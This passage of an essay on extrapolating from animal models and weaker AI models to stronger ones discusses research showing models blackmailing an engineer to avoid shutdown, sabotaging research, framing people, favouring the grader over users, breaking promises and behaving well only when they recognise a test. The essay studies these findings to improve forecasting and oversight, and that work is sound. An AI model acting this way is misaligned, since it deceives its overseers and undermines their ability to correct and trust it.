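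Steel's own answer is to compare only part of the process. Researchers first work out, step by step, how the substance causes cancer in the animal. They then compare the animal with people at the steps where the two are most likely to differ in a way that matters. They can often focus on the later steps, since an earlier difference matters only if it changes something later.

His example is aflatoxin, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and other crops. It causes liver cancer in rats. But *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) describes an experiment in which mice had no tumours even when their diet contained 150,000 parts per billion of aflatoxin. A diet with 8 parts per billion gave 70 percent of trout liver tumours within a year. Toxicologists needed to know whether people were more like rats or mice.

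Rats are a better guide than mice to how aflatoxin affects people. Enzymes in the liver first turn aflatoxin into a reactive form that can damage DNA, and other enzymes then neutralise that form. According to *Aflatoxin B1*, a review of the research, mouse liver cells neutralise it very efficiently, while human liver cells have a limited capacity to do so. Rats are also bad at it. Someone who compared only the first step would wrongly expect mice to get the most tumours, because mouse livers carry out that step almost twice as fast as rat livers and about five times as fast as human livers.

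Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, think Steel has not escaped the extrapolator's circle. They say the rats were redundant because researchers had to study human cells to make the comparison. This conclusion seems too strong. Tests on human cells in a dish can show how well the cells neutralise a poison, but not that a person who eats it for years will develop cancer. The rats supply evidence about the rest of the process.

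Their other objection is harder to answer, because researchers can miss a step altogether. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to reduce extra heartbeats, which seemed to lead to sudden death. The drugs did reduce them, but also set off a process that nobody suspected. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5 percent of those who took either of two such drugs died of heart-rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, against 1.2 percent of those who took a placebo.

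In AI, the stronger model whose behaviour researchers want to predict does not exist yet, so they cannot examine it directly. But they can train models of intermediate capability, save copies at any point during training and run the same test on each copy. They can also reasonably guess where the stronger model is likely to differ. It may be better at working out what its training rewards, better at recognising tests, and able to do things that weaker models could not.

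### More requests to the same model

The smallest extrapolation is from a model's behaviour in testing to the same model's behaviour in use. Suppose a company tries 10,000 requests before release and finds no serious failure. If the model fails seriously once in 100,000 requests on average, the test had a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. Ten million requests from users would then produce about a hundred serious failures.

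Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast such failures. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour, which can be far too unlikely to appear in a single answer. They then measured how the highest probability grew as they tried more requests. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests might have one chance in ten million of producing a recipe for a nerve agent, the riskiest of 1,000 one in a million, and the riskiest of 10,000 one in 100,000. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of ten million has one chance in a hundred.

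The highest probabilities did grow predictably, and Jones and colleagues could forecast failures, such as helping with dangerous chemistry or trying to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. But the forecasts apply to the same model that was tested, and a more capable model would have different probabilities. They also assume that users will send roughly the same mixture of requests as the testers did.

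### From one kind of situation to another

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behaviour out of its own models. The researchers used three tests, in which a model could reach its goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different texts and measured the length of the texts in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

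| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasons for declining | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with better reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on cases like those in the test worked well on the test, provided the answers gave good reasons. But it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation. The model trained to give ethical advice did better in the audits too, although its training conversations involved only talking. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave,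 the rate of misbehaviour on the tests was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

They think the trouble began because the older models' safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so a model given tools in a dramatic situation fell back on its original training text, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

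Good behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but a good score on one test does not show that it has. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. Their impression is that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing it examples alone, and that doing both works best.

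These experiments compare situations, not levels of capability. Anthropic has since used the successful methods on more capable models, and Kutasov and colleagues say that its models have been substantially better aligned since Claude Opus 4.5. This is some evidence that what works on a weaker model also works on a stronger one. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge because the company improved several other parts of the training at the same time.

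### Later versions of the same model

During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as both lead to the same results, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents might say that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones, while the other copy's said the reverse, though both kinds work equally well. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent,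 the 40-point gap measures how far the model favours the grader's preference over the users'.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the instructions, but a capable model might have recognised the test or not believed the instructions. They also had to describe two conflicting preferences, because in early trials the documents described only one and the models inferred others from it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, and reasoned that the leadership would want to comply. When the documents described conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

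Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the law. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. In another test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

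| What the documents said the grader rewards | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Someone who tested the two versions only when they believed that honesty would benefit them (the bottom row) would have seen broken promises fall from 24 percent to 9, and might have concluded that training was making the model more honest.

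The result comes from one run, and the trend was stronger on some sets of tasks than on others. The trend also has two possible causes, because the later version was both more capable and more heavily trained. If the training made it side with the grader, a company could perhaps avoid this tendency in an equally capable model by training it differently. If greater capability alone was enough, avoiding it would be much harder. Højmark and colleagues expect both causes to matter, since a model that understands its situation better can more easily discover that pleasing the grader is rewarded.

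Their finding may be compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who report that improvements in Claude's behaviour survived reinforcement learning and that the behaviour kept improving. The two companies trained their models differently and measured different things, and a model that was learning to please graders could also keep improving on tests of behaviour.

### Which traits spread in training

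A theory of why training favours some traits would be a better basis for a forecast than a trend alone. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, and nothing else changes the trait, the equation is

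change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get more reward than attempts without it, even if the reward does not depend on the trait itself. The researchers simulated a very simple model that chose from a fixed list of answers, and gave the answers a trait that had no effect on their reward. The trait became more common when it happened to occur with good answers and rarer when it occurred with bad ones. For instance, a model may become wordy without being rewarded for wordiness if the best answers happen to be long.

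A small advantage can compound over training until a rare behaviour becomes the usual one. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's attempts aim to please the grader and the rest aim to do what the user wants. The grader sometimes makes mistakes, so the grader-pleasing attempts score 0.92 on average and the others 0.90. Each round of training multiplies the odds of a grader-pleasing attempt by 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022. Such attempts make up 8 percent of the total after 100 rounds and 88 percent after 300. Someone who drew a straight line through the shares at the start and after 100 rounds would have expected about 23 percent after 300.

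*Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple mathematical model to study when training favours reward-seeking, which means aiming at whatever the grader rewards. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all at one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn rewards 10,000 times. If the company divides them evenly among 100 kinds of task, each such trick has only 100 chances, while working out what the grader rewards can help every time. In the paper's calculations, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

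More varied training may not solve this problem, because it favours both trying to do what people intend and trying to score well with the grader over narrow tricks. Which of the two strategies it favours more depends on how often the grader's mistakes make one score higher than the other. As with the theorems about instrumental convergence, the mathematical result rests on certain assumptions, and somebody has to check whether a real training run meets them.

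### Two readings of the same evidence

On one reading, all this gives the forecaster and her colleague a reasonable basis for predicting how the next model will behave. If a company trains that model much as it trained the last one, the same causes will be at work, which is the kind of fact Norton says an induction needs. They could also predict changes in behaviour. For example, someone who had seen the o3 results could predict that a longer training run of the same kind would produce a model even more sensitive to what the grader rewards.

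Other people think the comparison becomes unreliable once models can recognise tests. Suppose every model in a series misbehaves in 20 percent of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. A model that recognises 10 percent of tests will misbehave in 18 percent of all tests, one that recognises 50 percent will misbehave in 10 percent, and one that recognises 95 percent will misbehave in 1 percent. The test results improve from model to model, but behaviour outside the tests stays just as bad.

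Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a researcher recalls that the model scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, and that it had realised when it was being tested. It was also one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues found that its blackmail rate was near zero, but that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models recognising tests of reward-seeking. One model decided to side with users because it thought the graders would reward that.

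New options can also make the comparison unreliable. Imagine a model that takes a forbidden shortcut whenever it finds one, but can find one in only one of every thousand tasks. Testers will see it break the rules 0.1 percent of the time. If a more capable successor has the same tendency but finds a shortcut in every fifth task, it will break the rules 20 percent of the time, which is 200 times as often, even though its character hasn't changed.

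Testers can partly address both problems. They can show the weaker model a shortcut it would not have found and see whether the model uses it. They can also estimate how often each model recognises a test, and trust good results less as that share rises. In medicine, the arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a number of elderly patients. Howick and colleagues argue that doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks down the drug and frail old people have weaker livers. AI testers similarly know two ways in which a stronger model will differ. But they can only show a weaker model shortcuts they have thought of, and a much more capable model may find others.

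The first reading therefore seems more convincing when one model is only slightly stronger than the other and a company trained both in the same way. It becomes less convincing as the difference in strength grows, and nobody has measured how quickly.

### Forecasts made before the model exists

Suppose a company has trained four models, each more capable than the last, and is about to train a fifth by the same method. Before training starts, the forecaster and her colleague could study the first four and write down predictions for the fifth, such as how often it will break a promise under each belief about the grader, take a shortcut that someone shows it, or recognise a test. Someone else would design the test cases and keep them secret until the fifth model was ready.

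If the predictions were accurate to within a few points, and clearly better than assuming no change, they would support the view that behaviour carries over in a regular way. Several successes in a row would be much stronger evidence than one, especially if one of the new models was much better than its predecessor at recognising tests. The other view would gain support if the predictions held in obvious tests but failed where the model had no sign that it was being watched, or if the errors grew with the difference in capability between the models.

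Researchers could start with existing models, giving forecasters the weaker models' results and asking them to predict the strongest model's results. This would be quick and fairly cheap, but it would work only with forecasters who had not already read about the strongest model.

A model that recognised every test, however well disguised, would spoil the experiment by obeying throughout, which would make a forecast of obedience seem right. Evidence from inside the model might help. Højmark and colleagues mention a monitor that looks for signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. It found them in about 5 percent of a sample of training episodes, even where the instructions did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Researchers can check such a monitor on models that they have deliberately trained to please a grader. But to rely on it for a far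 more capable model, they would have to assume that this model represents graders in much the same way, which again treats weaker models as a guide to stronger ones.
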